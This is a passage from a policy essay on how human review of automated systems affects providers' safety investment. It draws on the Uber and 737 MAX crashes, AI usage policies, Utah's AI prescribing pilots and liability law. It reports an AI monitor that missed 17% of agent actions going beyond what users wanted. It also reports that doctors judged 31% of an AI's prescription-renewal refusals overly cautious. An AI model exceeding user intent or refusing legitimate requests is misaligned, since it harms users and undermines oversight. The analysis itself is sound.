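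Uber also reduced the human oversight itself. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

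Uber was both provider and deployer, so it wasn't shifting the work to another company's staff. The case looks more like a provider overestimating its reviewers than like moral hazard.

Arizona also required less of companies that tested cars with a person inside. Under an order of 1 March 2018, a company testing empty cars had to state in writing that the cars met federal safety standards or were exempt, and that they could reach a safe state after a failure. Companies with a person in each car didn't have to do this, so Uber filed no statement. This probably made little difference to Uber's design, because the order was 17 days old at the time of the crash and the state had no process for verifying the statements.

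The NTSB recommended that Arizona approve tests only after experts had reviewed the company's plan for handling crashes and inattentive operators. It also asked NHTSA, the road safety regulator, to make voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them.

### How assumptions about pilots shaped the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. To compensate, it added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

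During certification, a manufacturer rates how serious each failure would be. The rating determines how rare the failure has to be:

| Rating | Failure allowed at most about once in |
|---|---|
| Major | 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | 1 billion flight hours, and never from a single fault |

Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the stabiliser moving, could hold the nose up with the control column, and would immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve the force on the column. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, pilots would follow a memorised emergency procedure. It made these assumptions for all its models, and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA),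 the US aviation regulator, allowed them.

The "major" rating meant that Boeing did not have to use a second sensor or do the detailed analyses that trace how one broken part can cause a larger failure. Boeing counted 25 stall warnings during or shortly after take-off, mostly from faulty angle sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one per 10 million hours. A single sensor therefore easily met the limit for a major failure and was borderline for a hazardous one. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the ban on single faults would have ruled out the design.

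If nobody corrects it, repeated MCAS activation can destroy the aircraft. A failure rated "major" is allowed to occur 10,000 times as often as one rated "catastrophic". By the arithmetic used earlier for reviewers, pilots would therefore have to stop 99.99% of cases to keep crashes as rare as a "catastrophic" rating requires. Engineers don't assign ratings this way, but the calculation shows how much safety depended on pilots under the "major" rating. The NTSB describes three flights with the fault, and the crew saved the aircraft on only one of them, the Lion Air flight just before the first crash. That crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, whereas Boeing had assumed a response within three seconds.

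Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. On the real flights the fault also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator pilots therefore had an easier problem to diagnose.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each activation. During development, Boeing raised the maximum stabiliser movement per MCAS activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and kept the rating. Accounts conflict on whether the simulator tests covered the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing also proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed, so pilots were expected to correct a system they had not been told about.

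Boeing had some evidence against its assumptions. CBS News, reporting on a congressional investigation, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to unwanted activation and found the condition "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the result in six internal reports but didn't tell the FAA, and no FAA rule required it to.

This is the best-documented case of a company using an assumption about human review to justify a less reliable design, but it doesn't prove that the assumption led to the design. Boeing built MCAS as an extension of an older system in which one flight computer was in charge at a time, so it may have kept a single sensor out of habit. Lawmakers also suggested that Boeing wanted to save money and get the aircraft to market quickly, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

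### What changed in certification

The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations in September 2019. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to recheck any assessment that assumed pilots would respond to a failure immediately and correctly, and to account for every alert that might accompany the failure. It also asked the FAA to develop and require methods for testing such assumptions, and to set standards for systems that tell pilots which problem to deal with first. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found in 2002 that the available methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

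Before the MAX could fly again, the FAA required MCAS to use both sensors. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule, standardised the criteria for assessing aircraft systems, including flight controls. The agency then set an end-of-2025 deadline for new guidance on pilot reaction times, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. The FAA also planned a process to ensure that its engineers learn when a manufacturer changes a safety assessment.

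The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes further changes that Congress has ordered to the aircraft. Every MAX must get an additional calculated measure of the angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed alerts. The additional measure makes the system more reliable, and being able to silence the alerts makes the pilots' job easier. For newly built aircraft, the deadline is one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10 model. For aircraft already flying, it is three years after that certification.

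Both cases come from investigations of fatal crashes. If a company assumes that people will correct failures, and they always do, there is no crash to investigate. So these reports can show how relying on a person leads to a weaker design, but not how often it does.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family, as Streetsblog USA (2019) reported. In 2020, they charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

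The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology and its maker. Vasquez fits the description only in part, because she had no say in the braking design but could have put the phone away.

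Blaming the operator didn't fully protect Uber, which paid a settlement, lost its permission to test in Arizona and closed its Tempe operation two months after the crash. Boeing fared worse, although early comments about the MAX crashes often focused on the pilots. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The only person prosecuted, a former Boeing chief technical pilot, was acquitted.

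### Carmakers that choose to keep the driver watching

Carmakers can now sell automation that the driver must supervise, or automation that lets the driver look away. The choice affects who is responsible when the car makes a mistake.

| Product | Who has to watch the road | Who answers for a driving error |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | The driver | Mainly the driver, though courts can hold Tesla partly liable |
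| Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot | Nobody, until the car asks the driver to take over | Mercedes-Benz, if the system was at fault while in control |
| Waymo's robotaxis | Nobody in the car | Waymo |

Some carmakers have recently moved towards systems that drivers must supervise. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Stellantis had shelved a system that would have let drivers look away from the road, because of high costs, technical challenges and doubts about demand. In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class because of cost and weak demand, and promoted a supervised system for city streets instead. Other carmakers are moving away from driver supervision. General Motors plans to sell a car in 2028 that lets drivers look away, and Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat.

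The demand explanation is plausible. Drive Pilot worked only on certain motorways at limited speeds, and many buyers may prefer a car that handles city traffic even if they have to watch it. The cost explanation is harder to separate from the hypothesis, because a supervised car needs less backup equipment, as the ISO 26262 analysis of lane centring found. Regulation adds to the difference, because California requires a permit for testing or deploying systems that don't need constant supervision, but not for supervised ones.

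Human supervision doesn't remove all of the maker's liability. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash, even though the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. A carmaker that expects more verdicts like that has a stronger reason to invest in the safety of its supervised products too.

### Usage policies and contracts

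AI companies also write their own oversight requirements. Under Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025, businesses that use its models to advise consumers on subjects such as law, health care and insurance must have a qualified professional review the output before it becomes final. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit and medicine without human review. Google has a similar rule for automated decisions that could harm people's rights.

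These rules may well prevent harm, since the companies know that their models make mistakes they can't yet eliminate. But the customer pays for the reviewer, and the policies don't set a minimum share of mistakes that the reviewer must catch. If something goes wrong, the company can also point out that the customer had agreed to check the model's output.

The contracts limit what the provider would have to pay. In its standard consumer terms, OpenAI tells users to evaluate output for accuracy, "using human review as appropriate", and caps its liability at $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever is greater. Stanford's CodeX centre published figures in 2025 from TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, showing that 88% of AI vendors capped their liability and only 17% promised to comply with all applicable laws.

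These terms resemble those in the older health software contracts, but vendors of ordinary software cap their liability almost as often, whether or not anyone reviews the output. The caps therefore aren't good evidence that AI providers are relying on reviewers. Because of the caps, much of the incentive to invest has to come from customers who can tell which system is more accurate. The contracts also don't show how much a provider spent to prevent a loss, only who bears it.

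### Evidence that providers keep investing

Customers seem to reward accuracy. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it advertised that the model's answers with web search were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than those of its earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI made that improvement while telling users in its terms to check the output and capping its own liability. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the hypothesis, in which providers stop caring about errors once someone else has to check for them.

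A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because errors might have fallen faster if nobody had been expected to check. There is no comparison group of similar providers without reviewers. Waymo comes closest, since its cars have no driver to rely on. Kusano and colleagues (2025) found that over 56.7 million miles, those cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. This shows how safe a company can make a driverless system, but Waymo differs in too many other ways from carmakers that rely on a supervising driver to show how supervision affects investment.

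Some providers have invested in system safety in order to reduce human review. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for the user's permission before most actions that could change files or run commands. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of these requests, and worried that people who approve so many stop reading them. In October 2025 it introduced a sandbox, which restricts the files and websites the agent can reach. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. In 2026 Anthropic added a mode in which a second AI model checks actions and blocks those it judges risky. In Anthropic's tests, that model missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

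Here the burden of review encouraged investment in safety. Customers disliked being interrupted to approve actions, so Anthropic could make its product more attractive by building safeguards that made many of those approvals unnecessary. Anthropic would have gained less from building them if a law had required a person to approve every action however good the safeguards were.

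## Rules on the system itself: floors, design-first duties and limits on credit for reviewers

Anthropic benefited from its safeguards because its customers disliked approving every action. Where customers don't give a provider that incentive, a regulator can set rules for the system itself, so that the provider gains less by leaving errors for the reviewer to catch. Carmakers, chemical plants and medical device makers are already subject to such rules, though there is very little evidence on how the rules affect investment.

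### A safety floor that ignores the reviewer

The most direct rule requires the system to meet a minimum standard of reliability without counting human review. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors then doesn't help the provider pass, so relying on that reviewer can't push the system's own reliability below the minimum, though it can still remove the provider's reason to exceed it.

Regulators most readily set performance floors for a system when no person reviews its output. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading them. The trial enrolled 900 patients and had preset thresholds of 85% for detecting the disease and 82.5% for clearing people without it. The software scored 87.2% and 90.7%.

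A floor does more to prevent substitution when a person is also responsible. A 2024 NHTSA rule requires automatic emergency braking in nearly all new light vehicles by September 2029. In some of the required tests, nobody touches the brake pedal, even though a driver is responsible for braking on the road. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' trade association sued in January 2025, arguing that available technology couldn't meet the standard.

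Article 15 of the AI Act looks like a floor of this kind. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to design high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to maintain it throughout the system's life. The article applies to the system and doesn't mention human oversight, so the natural reading is that a good reviewer can't make up for a poor system. The legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance, a property that doesn't depend on who reads the software's output.

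But Article 15 contains no number, so it is a separate duty but not yet a floor, and a provider can argue about what level is appropriate. A provider might argue, for example, that a system meant to assist a radiologist who reads every scan needs less accuracy than one that works alone. Other provisions support this argument. Article 15 itself refers to "technical and organisational measures" against errors and faults, and Article 9 tells providers to consider how the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, work in combination. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, treats whether the provider has documented its error rates as a yes-or-no question, but says that whether the accuracy thresholds are suitable needs a contextual assessment.

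European standards might eventually supply the numbers. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies for methods of achieving and measuring accuracy, with metrics for particular kinds of system where justified. It did not ask for a single pass mark. By October 2026 the bodies had not published the standard on accuracy and robustness. A general standard could hardly set one threshold for both exam grading and tumour detection, so providers will probably choose their own thresholds unless someone writes standards for each product.

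Article 15 also requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. In theory this matters a good deal, because De Chiara and colleagues found that a provider invests efficiently when buyers know how accurate its system is. But a poorly chosen metric could undermine this effect. If 1% of scans show a tumour, software that labels every scan clear is 99% accurate but misses every tumour. A hospital needs to know the share of tumours the software misses, preferably on scans like its own.

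A floor can also cost more than the harm it prevents. In the worked example from De Chiara and colleagues' model, the provider chooses an accuracy of 0.527 with a reviewer and 0.633 without one. Forcing it to provide the higher accuracy when there is a reviewer would cost an extra 0.19 and prevent only 0.06 of expected harm. The floor is worthwhile in that example only because more accurate advice also lets more patients have operations that help them, which brings the total gain to about 0.33. A floor for a product whose errors are obvious and cheap to correct may bring no such extra benefit.

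### Design first, people last

Another approach requires the provider to remove hazards through design first, then add safeguards against whatever remains, and rely on people only for the rest. This rule needs no numerical minimum. For example, a nurse who connects a feeding tube to an intravenous line can kill the patient. The manufacturer can print a warning on the tube, but shaping the connectors so that the tube doesn't fit the line works even when the nurse is exhausted.

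ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, sets out this order, and Article 9 of the AI Act has a similar one. A shorter version appears in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of American product liability law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

| Rule | First | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
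| AI Act, Article 9 | Eliminate or reduce the risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible | Mitigation and control measures for risks that remain | Information for deployers, with training where appropriate |
| ISO 14971 | Inherently safe design and manufacture | Protective measures in the device or the manufacturing process | Safety information, with training where appropriate |
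| Restatement, section 2 | A safer design, if one is reasonable | No separate step | A warning, if no reasonable design removes the risk |

Article 9's order of measures works against substituting human review for safer design. A provider that considers only its own savings will value a fix less the more errors the reviewer would have caught anyway. The article requires it to make the fix if that is technically feasible, however good the reviewer is. A company that knows its scan reader misses tumours on images from one brand of scanner would have to try retraining the software before it could rely on telling radiologists to check those images twice.

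Article 9 is less strict than ISO 14971 about where a human reviewer ranks among safety measures. The middle step in ISO 14971 covers protections in the device or its manufacture, so a doctor who checks the output falls under the last step. Article 9's middle step is broad enough for a provider to put the doctor there, at the same level as technical safeguards. Design still comes first, but the provider knows much more than a regulator about what is feasible. Uber had technical reasons for switching off Volvo's emergency braking, and it resolved those problems within nine months of the fatal crash.

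Under the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, medical device manufacturers could not count information given to users as reducing risk. Such a rule is easy to enforce but wrong in some cases, because instructions for sterilising an instrument, for example, do prevent infections. The current edition, from 2019, lets manufacturers count safety information as a risk control if they verify that it is effective.

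The Restatement treats a product as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Comment l to section 2 adds that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design", because a warning may not reach the user, and the user may be inattentive or have little motivation to follow it. People who approve an AI system's output all day may be inattentive or unmotivated in much the same way.

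In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court followed this approach. A 16-inch tyre exploded after a mechanic mounted it on a 16.5-inch wheel, which the tyre's label warned against. The court still upheld the finding that the design was defective, because competitors used a safer design for the part of the tyre that grips the wheel. Goodrich had adopted that design before the ruling, so the case isn't evidence that the rule changed how much it invested in safety.

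Comment l is about warnings, and applying it to professional reviewers is an inference. The Restatement is much more lenient for products that reach patients through a doctor. Under section 6, the design of a prescription drug or device is defective only if reasonable doctors who knew its risks and benefits wouldn't prescribe it to any class of patients. Some courts have rejected that test. Scan-reading software is usually a prescription device in the United States, so where courts accept the test, its maker could get almost full credit for the radiologist's judgment.

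### A cap on the credit for a person

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries may count an operator as a safeguard, but only up to a limit. They estimate how often an accident would happen with no protection, then divide by a risk reduction factor for each independent layer of protection, such as an automatic shutdown or an operator who responds to an alarm. A factor of 10 means that the layer fails one time in ten. By common practice, an operator's response to an alarm counts for a factor of 10 at most.

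A plant gets even that credit only if the alarm is clear and the operator has a written procedure, training and enough time to act. The alarm also can't depend on the equipment whose failure it is supposed to report. The 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales shows why engineers are cautious. Operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before it.

Suppose a tank would overflow once every 10 years without protection, and the plant's target is once every 10,000 years. Protection must therefore make overflows 1,000 times less frequent. The plant can credit the operator with at most a factor of 10, so the equipment must provide at least a factor of 100. The table shows what happens if the operator actually stops 80% of overflows, which is a factor of 5.

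| Credit for the operator | Reduction the equipment must supply | Actual frequency of overflow |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | Once in 500 years |
| 10, the usual cap | 100 | Once in 5,000 years |
| None | 1,000 | Once in 50,000 years |

With the cap, overflows occur at twice the target rate, but they would occur at 20 times the target rate if a company could claim a factor of 100. The cap still allows substitution up to a factor of 10. It also means that a plant with excellent operators has to buy equipment it may not need and gets no credit for training them further. Nobody appears to have measured whether the cap makes plants invest more in equipment than they otherwise would.

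The same rule would have excluded the original design of MCAS on the 737 MAX. By the rough calculation in the previous section, Boeing's "major" rating relied on pilots to reduce the risk of a crash by a factor of 10,000. If the rating could have assumed a reduction of only 10, keeping crashes rarer than one in a billion flight hours would have required false activations to be rarer than one in 100 million. A single sensor, with about one stall warning per 10 million hours, would have missed that limit by roughly a factor of ten.

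A cap of 10 is probably too generous for AI review. Reviewers would have to catch 90% of errors to earn that much credit, and none of the groups described earlier averaged close to that. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study caught 34%, which reduces errors by a factor of about 1.5. If the required reduction were a factor of 1,000, the system itself would then have to supply a factor of about 670. A regulator could reasonably start with a cap of 1.5 or 2 and raise it for providers that show their reviewers do better.

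### Testing with and without the reviewer

To show that, a provider would need to test the system alone, the reviewer alone and the two together on the same cases. American device rules already require something similar. Since 2020, makers of several kinds of software that mark suspicious areas on scans have had to test the software by itself and show that doctors read scans better with it.

Publishing both results makes it harder for a provider to cut back unnoticed. If a hospital sees only the combined figure, a careful radiologist's work can mask a decline in the software's performance, much as the recruiters' results in Dell'Acqua's experiment masked the difference between the two weaker AIs.

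These tests are expensive because they need many doctors and a large set of cases with known answers, and each test covers only one version of the product. The results also may not carry over to ordinary work. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared American radiologists' readings of mammograms with and without an older generation of detection software. The radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. The study was observational, but it gives good reason to repeat tests after a product is on the market.

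Several writers would require proof that the reviewer is effective, as Green's plan for public agencies does. Manheim and Homewood's *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) accepts that a person in the loop can control a system, but only if the arrangement is deliberately designed and supported by "a substantive argument" that it works. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes that rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system. It also recommends that reviewers regularly work without the AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot.

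Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the AI Act already points this way. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so in their view a provider that merely tells reviewers about automation bias hasn't complied. Because a single decision rarely proves bias, they expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check time stamps for signs that reviewers weren't paying attention.

Proof that human review works mainly stops a provider from investing less in the system because it has a reviewer who catches almost nothing. Such proof doesn't protect investment by itself, and could even reduce it, because a liable provider can then rely on the reviewer with more confidence. To keep the provider investing, a regulator would need to combine such proof with a safety floor for the system, a cap on credit for reviewers, or published error rates for the system alone.

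### Removing review in stages

Instead of requiring review permanently, Utah lets companies earn their way out of it. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. The company's plan, as ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes it, has three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
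- For up to 500 more, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Its chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

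This gives Nolla a strong reason to reach the target, because it charges patients from $4.99 a month, which can't pay for much of two doctors' time. Its incentive to remove errors may also be stronger after it reaches the target. Doctors will no longer check prescriptions in advance and catch some of the errors, so each error Nolla removes will save it more. This depends on the provider paying for the harm, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability to users for physical or medical harm caused by the AI's output.

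The weak point is that the targets measure whether doctors agree with a prescription the AI has already written, so their check resembles the "primed" double checks in hospitals. Suppose that each doctor catches 34% of errors, like the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, that they miss errors independently, and that they never object to a correct prescription. Together they would catch 56%, and an AI that was wrong in almost 9% of cases would still reach 95% agreement. Doctors may do better on acne, which is simpler. Asking them to choose a treatment before seeing the AI's would remove most of the doubt.

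The pilot is also too small to detect rare harm. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If none of 500 does, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Acne creams seldom cause serious harm, so even a mediocre system would probably pass. For a riskier drug, ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients with no serious reactions.

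The results of an older Utah pilot depend heavily on how the company counts disagreements. Since early 2026, Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. In 97% of cases, either the first doctor or a second one found the renewal appropriate. Doctronic would miss a 95% target by the first measure but meet it by the second. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review.

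Doctronic's targets are vaguer than Nolla's. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists measures such as agreement with doctors and the share of renewals the AI approves, but sets no pass marks. Some of the measures, including the time a renewal takes, have little to do with safety. Doctors judged 31% of the AI's refusals to renew overly cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be right for patients who need their medicine, but it also shows that a company can improve its score by changing how cautious the AI is, without making it better at telling safe renewals from unsafe ones.

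The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, and called for the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the program was already operating safely because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. They added that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in one phase before starting the next. Seven months after the partnership began, Doctronic was still in the first phase. The state hasn't rushed to remove the doctors' review, although the company may have had too few patients to move on.

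Whether staged withdrawal keeps rewarding reliability depends on what happens if a system gets worse after passing. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and its error rate rises from 1% to 3%. A 10% sample would contain about three wrong prescriptions a month instead of one, and a doctor who catches a third of errors would notice only one of the three. The provider could save money on testing for months before anyone noticed the rise. Utah can change or cancel the Doctronic pilot at any time, but the plan for its last phase sets no error rate at which doctors would go back to checking every renewal.

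## Rules on who pays: liability, contracts and insurance

Utah's agreement with Nolla Health bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical harm, so a rise in wrong prescriptions could cost it money even if doctors missed the rise in their monthly samples. An advantage of liability is that nobody has to decide beforehand how accurate a system should be. But it affects a provider's investment in safety only if injured people can trace the harm to the software and collect from the provider rather than from the hospital.

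### Four ways to divide the damages

Suppose an undetected tumour leads to €500,000 in damages and radiologists catch 80% of the tumours the software misses (both numbers are invented). The table shows how much each side saves in damages by doing its job better.

| Who pays | Provider saves by removing one error | Hospital saves by catching one error |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Nothing | €500,000 |
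| Provider | €100,000 | Nothing |
| Each pays half | €50,000 | €250,000 |
| Provider if the radiologist checked properly, otherwise the hospital | €100,000 if the radiologist checks | Nothing, but skipping the check could cost it €500,000 |

The table leaves out reputation and the higher prices that well-informed hospitals may pay for accuracy.

Making liability depend on whether the user properly checked the software's output gives both the provider and the user a reason to take care, but a court would have to establish, for example, how closely a radiologist looked at a scan months or years earlier. Splitting the damages between them avoids that problem but weakens both incentives. Obidzinski and Oytana see a case for splitting damages when users overrate the software, because it reduces what the provider gains from their mistake. Under some conditions, it also leads users to put more effort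 into their own judgment.

If only the provider is liable for an AI system's errors, doctors may use the system too freely, and De Chiara and colleagues show that they may do so to shift liability. But a doctor who cares about reputation may instead avoid the system, because they expect to have too little reason to check its output later and a bad outcome would still embarrass them.

Even a provider that pays all the damages saves only €100,000 by removing an error. A court could restore the rest of the incentive by multiplying damages by 1/(1 − m), where m is the catch rate, which gives a multiplier of five here. But the court would need to know the catch rate, and the penalty would often be excessive, since an error that a radiologist corrects in seconds does little harm. More realistically, liability can preserve the remaining €100,000 incentive.

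### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service from that date. The 1985 directive still covers older products, so no court has yet applied the new rules to an AI system.

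The directive counts software as a product. Its preamble says developers of AI systems should be treated as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a legal news note.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the harm. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour that defective software also missed is a third party, so the patient can claim the full €500,000 from the provider. But a court may reduce the award if the injured person was at fault. A driver who was looking at a phone when they should have been supervising the car could lose part of their claim. The driver's mistake would not reduce the claim of a pedestrian hit by the same car.

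Article 15 prevents the provider from limiting this liability by contract, but only in relation to the injured person. The provider can apparently still make the hospital promise to reimburse it, as American health software vendors did. Even without such a promise, national law may let the provider recover part of the damages from a careless hospital. If a court assigned 60% of the damages to the hospital, removing an error would save the provider €40,000 rather than €100,000. The directive therefore protects the patient's compensation better than the provider's incentive to remove errors.

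Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

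The presumption about safety rules could give the AI Act's accuracy duty more force. If a provider breached that duty and a patient was hurt as a result, the patient might not need to prove separately that the software was defective.

Human review could still help the provider when a court decides what counts as a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the court must consider the product's instructions and reasonably foreseeable use. A provider could argue that nobody should expect software sold as an aid to radiologists to find every tumour. The patient could answer that a tired radiologist trusting the software is also a foreseeable use. If courts side with the provider, the radiologist's presence will lower the standard the software has to meet, and Article 13 will not help the patient.

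The directive also covers only some kinds of harm: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data not used for work. A job applicant whom software wrongly rejects usually has no claim under the directive, although the AI Act will require human oversight of hiring systems. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims for a broader range of damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025, and Bauer reports that no successor is planned. In hiring and credit, a provider's liability therefore depends largely on other national and EU rules.

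### American law and two opposing bills

In the United States, liability for AI is mostly a matter of state law. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for an advocacy group, Haykel (2025) explains that American courts have typically treated standalone software as a service. That keeps it outside the strict rules for defective products, so a victim usually has to prove that the company was negligent, meaning it didn't take reasonable care. In many states a defendant also pays only for its own share of the fault, so a reviewer's mistake can reduce what the provider owes.

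This may be changing. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot to proceed. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that courts have only recently begun to hear the first large group of injury lawsuits over general-purpose AI models. Many of these concern people who talked to a chatbot directly, so they won't settle who pays when a professional was supposed to check the output.

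A California law in force since January 2026 prevents companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another person was at fault, so a developer can blame the human reviewer.

Two bills in Congress would change the rules for the whole country, in opposite directions. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* in June of that year. It would protect a developer from lawsuits over AI errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the system to serve a client. The developer would lose this protection for reckless or wilful misconduct. To qualify, it would have to publish:

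- a "model card" describing how it tested the system and how well the system performed
- the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, except for certain trade secrets
- documentation of known limitations and failures

The press release *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) presents the legislation as leaving responsibility with professionals, who it says would keep their legal duty to verify the AI's output and stand behind their advice.

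The RISE Act would therefore reward a developer for having a professional between its product and the client. Publishing test results could offset some of the lost incentive by helping buyers choose accurate systems. But a radiologist might not be able to tell from the average performance reported in a model card how often the software misses tumours on the hospital's own scanner. The bill also sets no minimum performance. It gives the developer 30 days to update its documents after discovering a serious new kind of failure, so a developer can avoid that obligation by not looking for failures.

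The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would put most of the liability on the developer. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, and could have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A hospital whose radiologist merely overlooked an error would normally not be liable under the bill, though it could still face a separate malpractice claim.

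The AI LEAD Act also restricts contract terms more than the EU directive does. It would bar developers from making deployers waive their rights or accept unreasonable limits on the developer's liability. That would protect the hospital as well as the patient, and might invalidate some of the liability caps that AI vendors now use.

Neither bill has become law. AIP's legislative tracker lists no co-sponsors for the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025 and no action since its introduction. Digital Policy Alert, another tracker, lists the AI LEAD Act as under deliberation. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

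### What happened when employers had to pay for accidents

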